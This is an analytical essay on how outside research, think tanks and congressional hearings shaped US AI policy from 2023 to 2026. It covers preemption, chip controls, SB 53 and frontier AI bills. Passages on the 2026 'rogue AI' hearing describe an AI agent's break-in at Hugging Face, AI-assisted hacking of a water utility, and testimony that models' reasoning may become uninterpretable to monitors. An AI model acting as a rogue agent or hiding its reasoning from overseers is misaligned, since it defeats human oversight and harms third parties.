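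An unusual phrase from a paper is stronger evidence that a senator took an idea from it than a common phrase is. Suppose we think it equally likely that he did or didn't take the idea from the paper, and he then calls for "one national standard". If he would say this 90% of the time after reading the paper and 80% of the time otherwise, the odds move only from 1:1 to 9:8. If he instead uses an odd phrase from the paper, one he would use 40% of the time after reading it and 4% of the time otherwise, the odds become 10:1. These percentages are invented, and in a real case we would have to guess them.

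Even when there is a proven link between a paper and a politician, the politician might have done much the same thing without the paper, under another name. This is the main difficulty with the best-documented AI case.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2024 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute published a paper proposing a "learning period moratorium" on AI rules, and six days later he attached it to his testimony before Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Thierer wanted Congress to block new AI agencies, licensing schemes and open-ended liability, along with state and local rules that would interfere with a national market. He argued that a pause would give small companies room to grow and policymakers time to learn which problems needed new rules. Existing laws, including those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply to AI.

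Thierer's main precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing "multiple and discriminatory" taxes on online commerce. Congress made it permanent in 2016. The comparison is limited because legislators in 1998 knew roughly what the states were giving up, whereas a moratorium on AI rules would hold back laws on anything from hiring to deepfakes before anyone knew which of them the public would need. Thierer conceded part of this when he wrote that preemption would be challenging because AI touches almost every field.

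In April 2025, Thierer took the idea of a moratorium to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose privacy working group had asked for comments on topics including state AI laws. *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025) is addressed to the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, and quotes Guthrie's warning against regulating like Europe or California. Thierer would have preferred Congress to preempt state laws comprehensively, but he doubted that it could agree on a federal framework. He called a moratorium "a way out of this predicament", since Congress would have to agree only on what to stop.

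On 8 May Cruz, who by then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, asked four technology executives whether they would support a "10-year learning period" for state AI regulation or some other form of preemption. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he wasn't sure what a ten-year learning period meant, but that one light federal approach sounded great (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). The others agreed. That weekend Guthrie released the text of a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

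Democrats tried to remove the ban in committee but lost 24 to 29, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). A week later Thierer testified in favour of a moratorium before one of the committee's subcommittees. His testimony can't have shaped the text, because the committee had already passed it, as he noted in *Adam Thierer Testimony*. The House approved the whole bill the day after he testified.

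### How much of it came from R Street

Thierer said he had floated the idea in 2024 but had written none of the text Congress was considering, according to a news report excerpted in R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. A comparison of his paper with the House bill supports his account.

| | Thierer's paper, May 2024 | House bill, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI rules | Paused as well | Not paused |
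| State AI rules | Blocked if they interfere with a national market | Blocked if they regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions |
| Length | Not specified | Ten years |
| Left to the states | Some traditional areas, such as education, insurance and law enforcement | Technology-neutral laws |

The biggest change was that the House restrained only the states and left Congress free to act or do nothing, whereas Thierer had proposed restraining both the federal government and the states. The ten-year term did not come from his paper either. Cruz told his committee that Congress had enacted a ten-year internet tax moratorium in 1998, but StateScoop notes that the original law ran for three years. A simpler explanation may be that Congress tends to plan budget bills over ten years.

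The best evidence that Thierer influenced Cruz is Cruz's phrase "learning period", which resembles Thierer's wording and which few people would use by chance. Hendrix quotes Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, who noticed the resemblance. Cruz also used the same 1998 precedent as Thierer.

But Cruz had held much of this view before Thierer's paper came out. In a statement for a September 2023 hearing, he praised Congress's restraint towards the early internet and proposed, "let's pause before we regulate" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz*). In March 2024 he and former senator Phil Gramm made a similar case against Biden's policy in the Wall Street Journal (available online as Cruz and Gramm 2024, *Biden and AI*). Thierer's paper links to that article, so he and Cruz probably drew on each other's ideas. R Street had also submitted a statement for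 the 2023 hearing, and nobody outside the two offices can say who persuaded whom.

Guthrie said the House text came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and other members of the House's AI task force, so Cruz wasn't its source. Obernolte already wanted federal rules to replace state ones. At an April 2025 hearing, the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data, asked for "one federal standard", and Obernolte agreed that Congress had little time left before the states got too far ahead (Insurance Journal, 2025). Other writers were making arguments related to Thierer's. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) published theirs, *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, less than three weeks after his, and an article in The Washington Times (2024) used the internet tax precedent in September 2024.

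Thierer seems to have given a name, a precedent and a legal shortcut to politicians who already wanted to stop state AI laws. The shortcut may have mattered most, because members who wanted a national framework couldn't agree on one, and a moratorium let them block state laws anyway. Testing this would require knowing whether Obernolte's staff had considered a moratorium before May 2024, which their drafts and emails would probably show.

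In December 2024, the task force that Obernolte had helped to lead published a 273-page report with 85 recommendations, which took far more work than Thierer's short paper. At the markup, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez complained that Congress had enacted none of the report's proposals, and she blamed lobbying by the technology industry. Lobbying may be part of the reason, but adopting 85 recommendations also requires many separate decisions instead of the single one needed for a moratorium.

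### The Senate vote and what followed

The House had put the moratorium in a budget bill because such a bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but everything in it must directly affect the budget. Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money, which states would get only if they agreed not to regulate AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Manufacturers and retailers supported the Senate version, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*.

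Seventeen Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general opposed a moratorium. Gundani (2025) recounts in *AI Regulation and Federalism* how a five-year compromise then failed. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had at first supported the moratorium, decided it could weaken protections for groups including children and musicians. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

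That count understates support for the moratorium. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters had little to gain from losing a recorded vote. According to The Dispatch, only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, so Cruz must have voted to remove his own proposal. Cruz then told reporters that it would "absolutely" come back.

Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported, and the effort then moved to the executive branch. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps:

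- On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft statement saying that federal rules can displace a conflicting state law like Colorado's.

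EPIC, a privacy group, replies that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. No court had ruled on the commission's theory by late November. Congress has passed no preemption law, but *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed preempting state laws for three years. One of the draft's two sponsors has since called for federal rules that would let stricter state laws stand, nearly the opposite of what Thierer wanted.

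Colorado may be where the campaign achieved the most. In May 2026, the state replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a narrower one based on notices to the public. By then, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the old law. But Governor Jared Polis had worried about that law when he signed it and had later called for a special session to fix it, so Colorado might well have weakened it without pressure from Washington.

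### CSET and the chip controls

Outsiders can also influence policy by taking government jobs. In the two years before President Biden took office, CSET, a Georgetown University centre, mapped the supply chain for advanced chips and identified the steps that China could not perform itself. Saif Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) argued that the United States and its allies should use their control of chipmaking equipment to keep their lead. Khan then joined the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on security. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022.

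Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show how another CSET researcher followed them. Matheny brought in Benjamin Buchanan, who directed the centre's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help write the administration's AI policies. Buchanan came under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow experts from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month. Semafor, a news site, later called him "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict chip exports. The main controls came in October 2022.

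Critics see a conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for nearly all of CSET's work, invested in Anthropic around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. In letters to federal agencies in 2024, Cruz wrote that borrowed AI experts might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders.

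Buchanan told the newspaper that he had complied with all legal and ethics rules and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Trump had also hired AI experts under the same law. The payment records support his account, since they show that the government covered his pay while he worked there.

The order of events helps him more. CSET was publishing on chip controls before Anthropic existed, so its researchers can't have formed their views to protect Moskovitz's stake. Anthropic had not yet released a product when the controls took effect, and the letter the Washington Examiner cites came more than two years later. The newspaper also reports that the Trump administration rescinded the rule on chip exports. This probably refers to a separate January 2025 rule on worldwide exports, because the 2022 restrictions on China stayed in place.

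CSET may have changed the policy even if no company paid to influence it, but the government was already moving in that direction. The first Trump administration had cut Huawei off from American chip technology and had pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Matheny was one of the commissioners, so the recommendation wasn't wholly independent of CSET.

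CSET's research probably influenced the design of the controls more than the decision to impose them. The October 2022 rules restricted several steps of the supply chain at once. To write them, officials needed a detailed map of that chain, which CSET had spent two years developing. CSET's former staff could also correct a draft the same day, which officials could not get from a published report.

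It is still hard to say whether the policy came from CSET or from the White House, because presidents hire people whose views they like. Biden's advisers may have already wanted to restrict China's access to chips and chosen Matheny and Buchanan for that reason. In that case, their research got them hired, but the White House's own views led to the policy. Without Matheny and Buchanan, the administration might have found others who agreed with it, though few would have known the supply chain as well.

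### A report that the governor asked for

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. He asked a group of experts for advice on what to do instead. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, that June. The report took no position on any particular bill.

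State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, was already working on a smaller bill, SB 53. Its early text covered protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added requirements that companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and said he had based them on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and his office said it built on the report.

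| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | The report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers must publish them | Favours more disclosure | Large developers must publish them |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Favours a reporting system | Report within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Favours protection | Protected |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | Favours outside evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Developers must say how they use outside evaluators, but need not have an audit |
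| Developers covered | Set by computing power and training cost | Advises against relying on computing power alone | Set by computing power, with most duties limited to those with revenue above $500 million |

Senator Wiener's earlier, vetoed bill already contained the law's three main duties, so he didn't get them from the academic panel's report. Comparing only the last two columns therefore overstates how much the report shaped the law.

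SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and its broad duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. This fits the report's emphasis on disclosure, but a simpler explanation also fits: Wiener had lost once and wanted a bill that Newsom would sign. The report's clearest contribution may have been showing Wiener what that bill could contain. It also gave the governor a respectable reason to approve in 2025 some things he had rejected in a larger package a year earlier.

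The recommendation on outside evaluation had the least effect on the law. Wiener's July text included yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. The law also doesn't give special legal protection to independent researchers who test models. Companies generally find it easier to publish a plan than to let somebody check it, so the parts of the report that became law may be those that met the least resistance.

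A commission has one large advantage over Thierer's method, which is that the official who will make the decision has asked for the advice. A governor would also find it hard to veto a bill that follows advice he requested. The disadvantage is that he picks the advisers. Newsom could predict fairly well that this group would not recommend reviving SB 1047.

### Experiments on officials' use of research

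Experiments can measure influence directly, because researchers randomly choose who receives advice and can observe what happens without it. In the best-known experiment, *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they saw the results. They also valued studies with larger samples more highly.

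A second experiment tested whether information changed what the towns did. The researchers invited a random selection of mayors to a session on reminder letters to taxpayers, which earlier studies had found to be a cheap way to collect more tax. Learning about that research made a town about 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters.

This is strong evidence that research can change policy, but the conditions were close to ideal. A mayor can send letters without asking a legislature, hardly anyone lobbies against them, and several trials had shown that they worked. Such conditions are rare in AI policy. Nobody has randomly assigned safety audits to AI companies, and a federal audit law would need 60 votes in the Senate against organised opposition. The result probably applies best to small administrative choices, such as what an incident form should ask.

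In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) randomly chose US congressional offices to receive help from a programme that connected them with researchers on child and family policy. Staff in those offices came to value research more as a way to understand issues, and the bills the offices introduced made more use of it. Congress is the right institution to study for AI, and the programme resembles what think tanks already do for congressional aides. But most bills die in committee, so using more research in them may not change the law. Child policy also has decades of studies to draw on, while much of the evidence about AI models is out of date within a year.

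Officials often fail to act even on evidence they helped produce. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines what happened after 73 trials in which 30 American cities tested small changes to their messages to residents. The cities adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence was a weak predictor of adoption. The best predictor was whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial, with adoption at 67% for existing messages and 12% for new ones.

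If the same inertia exists in Washington, outsiders will do better with proposals that adjust something the government already does. The chip controls fit this pattern because the Commerce Department had licensed exports for decades and needed no new statute, while a proposal for a new AI regulator doesn't fit it. Two examples can't establish the rule, and a letter about an unpaid bill is much simpler than an export ban.

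Party also affects which research gets used. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) linked documents from congressional committees and think tanks to the scientific papers they cite. Between 1995 and 2021, documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from Republican-controlled ones. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely to cite research as those from right-leaning ones. The two sides also cited largely different papers, even on the same issues.

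This study was observational and counted citations, which are imperfect evidence of influence because a committee may have made up its mind before reading the papers it cites. AI policy has also divided the parties less neatly than many subjects have, and some Republican governors opposed the moratorium. If the old pattern holds, House committees will cite more AI research after Democrats take control in January 2027, but this may not change their bills.

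## What congressional hearings on AI have led to

A congressional hearing can lead to a public record, attention, a bill or a law. The record is almost guaranteed, because committees usually publish testimony. Attention depends on that week's news and how famous the witnesses are. A single member can introduce a bill, but to become law it must pass both chambers and normally needs the president's approval. In recent Congresses, only about one bill in 50 across all subjects has become law, so the absence of a law is weak evidence that a hearing was useless. A bill introduced soon after a hearing is also weak evidence that the hearing worked, because the sponsor may have planned it beforehand.

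### The 2023 hearings and the plan for licences

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI gave what is probably the best-known testimony on AI. He told Richard Blumenthal's Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. He also asked for independent audits. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, wanted an agency too. Christina Montgomery of IBM thought the government should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

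Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, doubted that an agency would work. He said industries usually capture the agencies meant to watch them, and he preferred to let injured people sue.

On 25 July the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the professors Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks, and he asked for mandatory testing of new models. Russell wanted a regulator that could take unsafe systems off the market.

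Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework on 8 September. Under it, an independent body would license developers of advanced models, and people could sue companies whose AI had harmed them. Hawley had accepted an oversight body less than four months after publicly explaining why he disliked the idea. Few AI hearings offer such clear evidence of a senator's views before and after. But the framework also included the right to sue that he had asked for in May, so he may have accepted the body as part of a bargain with Blumenthal, not because a witness persuaded him.

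The framework was an outline, and the two senators took another two years to turn part of it into a bill on testing. The bill would require developers above a certain level of computing power to submit their models to an Energy Department programme before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September 2026 the senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

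The public record of the 2023 hearings has proved more useful than the framework. In May 2025 Ted Cruz asked Altman what a heavy-handed system of prior government approval would do to America's position in AI, and Altman said it would be disastrous. His answer doesn't flatly contradict his earlier testimony, because Cruz had described an unattractive version of licensing. But anyone can compare the two transcripts, and a senator who proposes licences today can ask Altman what changed. His remarks to about 60 House members at a private dinner the night before the 2023 hearing can't be checked in this way.

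At a less famous hearing on 22 June 2023, Jason Matheny of RAND told the House science committee that companies should have to report very large training runs, such as those above 10²⁶ computing operations. Matheny also wanted cloud companies to check the identity of customers who train large models, according to Hendrix's transcript. President Biden's order used the same 10²⁶ threshold four months later, and California's SB 53 also uses it. A specific number is easier to trace than a call for audits or licences, which many people were making in 2023. But RAND was also sending the White House draft text, so the number may have reached officials that way rather than through the hearing.

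### Former insiders and the whistleblower bill

On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from four people who had worked at or with AI companies. Helen Toner and William Saunders had been at OpenAI, Margaret Mitchell at Google and David Evan Harris at Meta. Saunders described a security weakness that no outsider could have discovered by using ChatGPT. He testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

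Toner's requests included legal protection for whistleblowers. Existing laws mostly protect employees who report that their employer is breaking the law, but an AI company can do something dangerous without breaking any law. Eight months later Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with senators from both parties, including Hawley. It would forbid AI companies from punishing employees or contractors who report serious security flaws or dangers to the public. An employee fired for such a report could complain to the Labor Department and, if it took too long, go to court. Companies could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights.

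The hearing probably strengthened the case for the bill, but Grassley was already interested in the issue. OpenAI's restrictive exit contracts had become public in May 2024, and whistleblowers complained about the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission that July. Grassley wrote to Altman about the contracts on 1 August, almost seven weeks before the hearing. His bill went to the Senate committee responsible for labour and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. SB 53 already gives whistleblowers in California some protection.

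### The hearing on rogue agents

The two senators behind the 2023 framework each wrote to Altman on 9 September 2026 about the break-in at Hugging Face, three weeks before the hearing on it. Blumenthal wrote after reporting in the New York Times, according to the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026). Hawley cited "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

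Hawley held that hearing on 30 September in the subcommittee he chairs, which is responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. It is an odd place to make AI policy. But a chair can hold a hearing on almost anything with some connection to the subcommittee's work, whereas a bill usually has to go through whichever committee is responsible for its subject. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists the witnesses:

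- Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR
- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial systems from hackers
- Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project

OpenAI said Altman's invitation had arrived only on the Friday before the hearing. A spokesperson added that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Five days is short notice for a chief executive, though OpenAI could have offered another date or sent someone else. Its answer also shows how little a company loses by staying away, because OpenAI could make its case to the same members in private, where Painter and Kokotajlo could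 not reply.

Some of the questions produced useful information. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Liu reports that researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that they couldn't fully understand. This matters for regulation because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to catch it misbehaving. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet.

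Gaudette's evidence was less alarming but easier to act on. In one of his examples, reported by Liu, a hacker used AI to attack the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI guided the hacker to the network that runs the machinery and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly.

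### Who should pay when an agent does damage

Hawley mainly argued that AI agents are products, and that a company that makes one recklessly should pay for the harm. Ohm told him that existing law might allow some claims, such as for negligence, defective products or unfair business practices, but he expected years of confusing court decisions. Criminal law is harder to use because it often requires proof of intent, a requirement legislators wrote with human offenders in mind.

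Hawley and Ohm disagreed about how much a victim should have to prove. Hawley's planned bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. In a case like the July break-in, Hugging Face would probably have to show that OpenAI consciously ignored a serious risk when it ran the test with its hacking filters off. Ohm wanted Congress to consider strict liability, under which the victim only has to show that the agent caused the harm. According to Liu, he proposed this for physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The break-in injured no one, and a site for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure, so this rule might not have covered the incident that led to the hearing.

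Hawley announced his liability bill on 29 September, the day before Ohm testified, so he cannot have got the idea from Ohm's testimony, though the testimony could still change the bill's details.

### The argument about China

Several senators worried more about losing to China than about who should pay. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that if the United States paused, China would not. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, thought policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego questioned the assumption about China, asking why a government that tightly controls the internet and social media would let AI agents operate unchecked in its own economy.

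The question matters because if the Chinese government restrains its companies for its own reasons, American safety rules would reduce the American lead less than Ernst fears. But Hawley had assembled a panel on AI testing, law and industrial security, and none of the five witnesses was there as a specialist in Chinese policy. The "AI nationalism" that Leach found in the 2023 hearings had persisted for three years, and a committee had again discussed it without witnesses who could test its claims.

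### The private briefing

Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported a week beforehand that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had invited senators of both parties to a closed one-hour session on 16 September. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for greater caution with AI, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Sanders scheduled nobody from the large AI companies.

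If the briefing went ahead as planned, it had the usual weakness of private briefings: all three speakers worry about AI, so none would have had a strong reason to object to the others. OpenAI's dozens of meetings had the same weakness, except that the company's critics were the ones missing. Hawley's hearing also lacked anyone from a frontier developer, but OpenAI could at least read the testimony afterwards and correct it.

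### Three bills in December 2026

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
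|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a House Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Senate Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, House Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a House Republican |
| Who evaluates the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main rule | No binding federal safety standards | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | Models must meet standards that the government sets |

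Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach to releases into law. They consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which seems to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much the company puts into developing them. The centre could use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

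SAFE AI's weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, so they would begin only in July 2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. The sponsors released an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December. They were still asking experts for comments, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

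FRONTIER has the longest history. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, began with the June draft that would have preempted state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill they introduced in July, which has several tiers of duties. Any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the number Matheny had used, would have to report incidents. Companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in recent spending on AI development would also have to publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly audits.

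The July version let the commerce secretary restrict a model in an emergency, with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. A developer could demand a fast hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order. But according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it threatened imminent catastrophe.

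Preemption changed most between versions. The July bill replaced the three-year limit with a permanent bar on new state duties for developers concerning catastrophic risks. The December revision does not preempt stronger state laws. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists at least three Republican sponsors for the July bill. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised one, but Trahan says they are still talking. Congress may therefore have to choose between a bill that satisfies the states and one that has enough Republican votes.

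### What witnesses and think tanks had asked for

Much of what the three bills contain resembles something that an outsider, or Altman, had requested in public.

| Request | Who made it | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for the most capable models | Altman, May 2023 | Approval before release, in MONITOR |
| Mandatory independent audits | Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other groups, September 2026 | Independent evaluation, in FRONTIER and MONITOR |
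| Evaluators inside companies during development | Hobbhahn, September 2026 | Government evaluators, in SAFE AI |
| Strict liability for harm by AI agents | Ohm, September 2026 | Liability for unintended actions, in SAFE AI |
| Less computing power for automating AI research | Kokotajlo, September 2026 | Limits on what companies put into development, in SAFE AI |

Kokotajlo's request is the most distinctive. He told senators that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested that this share could fall to, for example, 10%. SAFE AI would let officials impose such a limit, though it sets no figure itself. Few earlier bills had contained anything similar, which makes a link to his testimony seem more plausible.

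But the idea of slowing AI research was already well known. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the government to support work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says another bill, which would require officials to monitor how AI systems improve themselves, "responds directly" to that statement. The idea in SAFE AI could have come from the statement, from Kokotajlo, or from both.

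Evaluators inside companies also had support before Hobbhahn testified. On 13 September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors were one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (Schiff, 2026). He also wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers. With so many sources, he might struggle to say where the suggestion came from.

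The drafting of the FRONTIER Act left better evidence of influence than the hearings did. Trahan said that Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had criticised the June draft, that her office had worked with the group to address its concerns, and that the group then supported the July bill. Her account identifies who gave advice and at what stage, though sponsors have an obvious reason to flatter new supporters. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) remained critical of the July version, objecting that preemption had no end date and that developers would decide for themselves whether to release a high-risk model. Trahan's December revision addresses the first objection, but she may have made the change because Democrats had since won both chambers and she had less need to offer Republicans preemption.

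AI companies write proposals too. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a leaked draft Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. He thinks the draft might even have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The three December bills are closer to what the outside groups wanted than to the draft Hashim describes, though their sponsors can be strict because they have not yet needed anyone's vote.

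### Why so few bills pass

House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely controls which bills get a vote, signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. He also warned Congress not to "smother American innovation". President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax.

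The Senate had a similar problem in mid-September, when senators had competing proposals for an AI "kill switch", a ban on superintelligence and mandatory testing, but no date for a vote on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Competing bills let many members show concern without compromising on one text.

Congress passed one law on AI after Trump returned to office, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The House passed it 409 to 2. Unlike a licensing law, the bill addressed harm to identifiable victims, faced little organised opposition, had the support of the president's wife and did not regulate how companies train their models.

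Solender points out that crises have often brought the parties together, as when Congress passed large bills on infrastructure and semiconductors after the pandemic. In September 2026, warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had some of this effect, reviving existing bipartisan bills. When Democrats take control of both chambers in January, Johnson will lose his power over the House agenda, but supporters of a strict law will still need 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign it.

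### Why the promises came first

The White House has twice announced promises from AI companies just before a major hearing. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden on 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified. Trump signed his accord with executives on 29 September 2026, the day before Hawley's hearing. The timing doesn't show that the hearings prompted either agreement. Biden's team had already met the leaders of four of the companies on 4 May 2023, before Altman's testimony.

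A simpler explanation is that promises are easier to get than laws. A president needs only a handful of executives to agree to terms they find acceptable. The accord also let Trump, who opposes heavy regulation, respond to public alarm without asking Congress for a law. Companies can hope that a promise will make a law seem less urgent. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", tacitly admitting that it is not legally binding. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, said that lawmakers would have to make sure such commitments were not "just empty declarations".

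The companies' agreement still has the advantage of speed, since they have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, about a year and a half before most of SAFE AI could take effect. Congress will also learn from seeing which companies keep that promise.

### A commission on AI

Zoë Baird, who advised the commerce secretary on technology under Biden, thinks Congress needs a commission before it settles the rules. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), she proposes a bipartisan group with six months to produce a first report. Its members would include leaders of the relevant committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public and of business, including AI developers. They would answer four questions:

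- What should the federal government do about AI, and what abilities does it need to do it?
- What are the responsibilities of the companies that build and use AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should companies, agencies and allies share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

In the meantime, she thinks Congress should immediately require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside companies.

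The best argument for a commission is that it would have time to work through disagreements. A commissioner can spend weeks on a dispute about liability, while a member of Congress at a hearing gets five minutes with a whole panel. Committee leaders who helped write a recommendation might also defend it when it became a bill.

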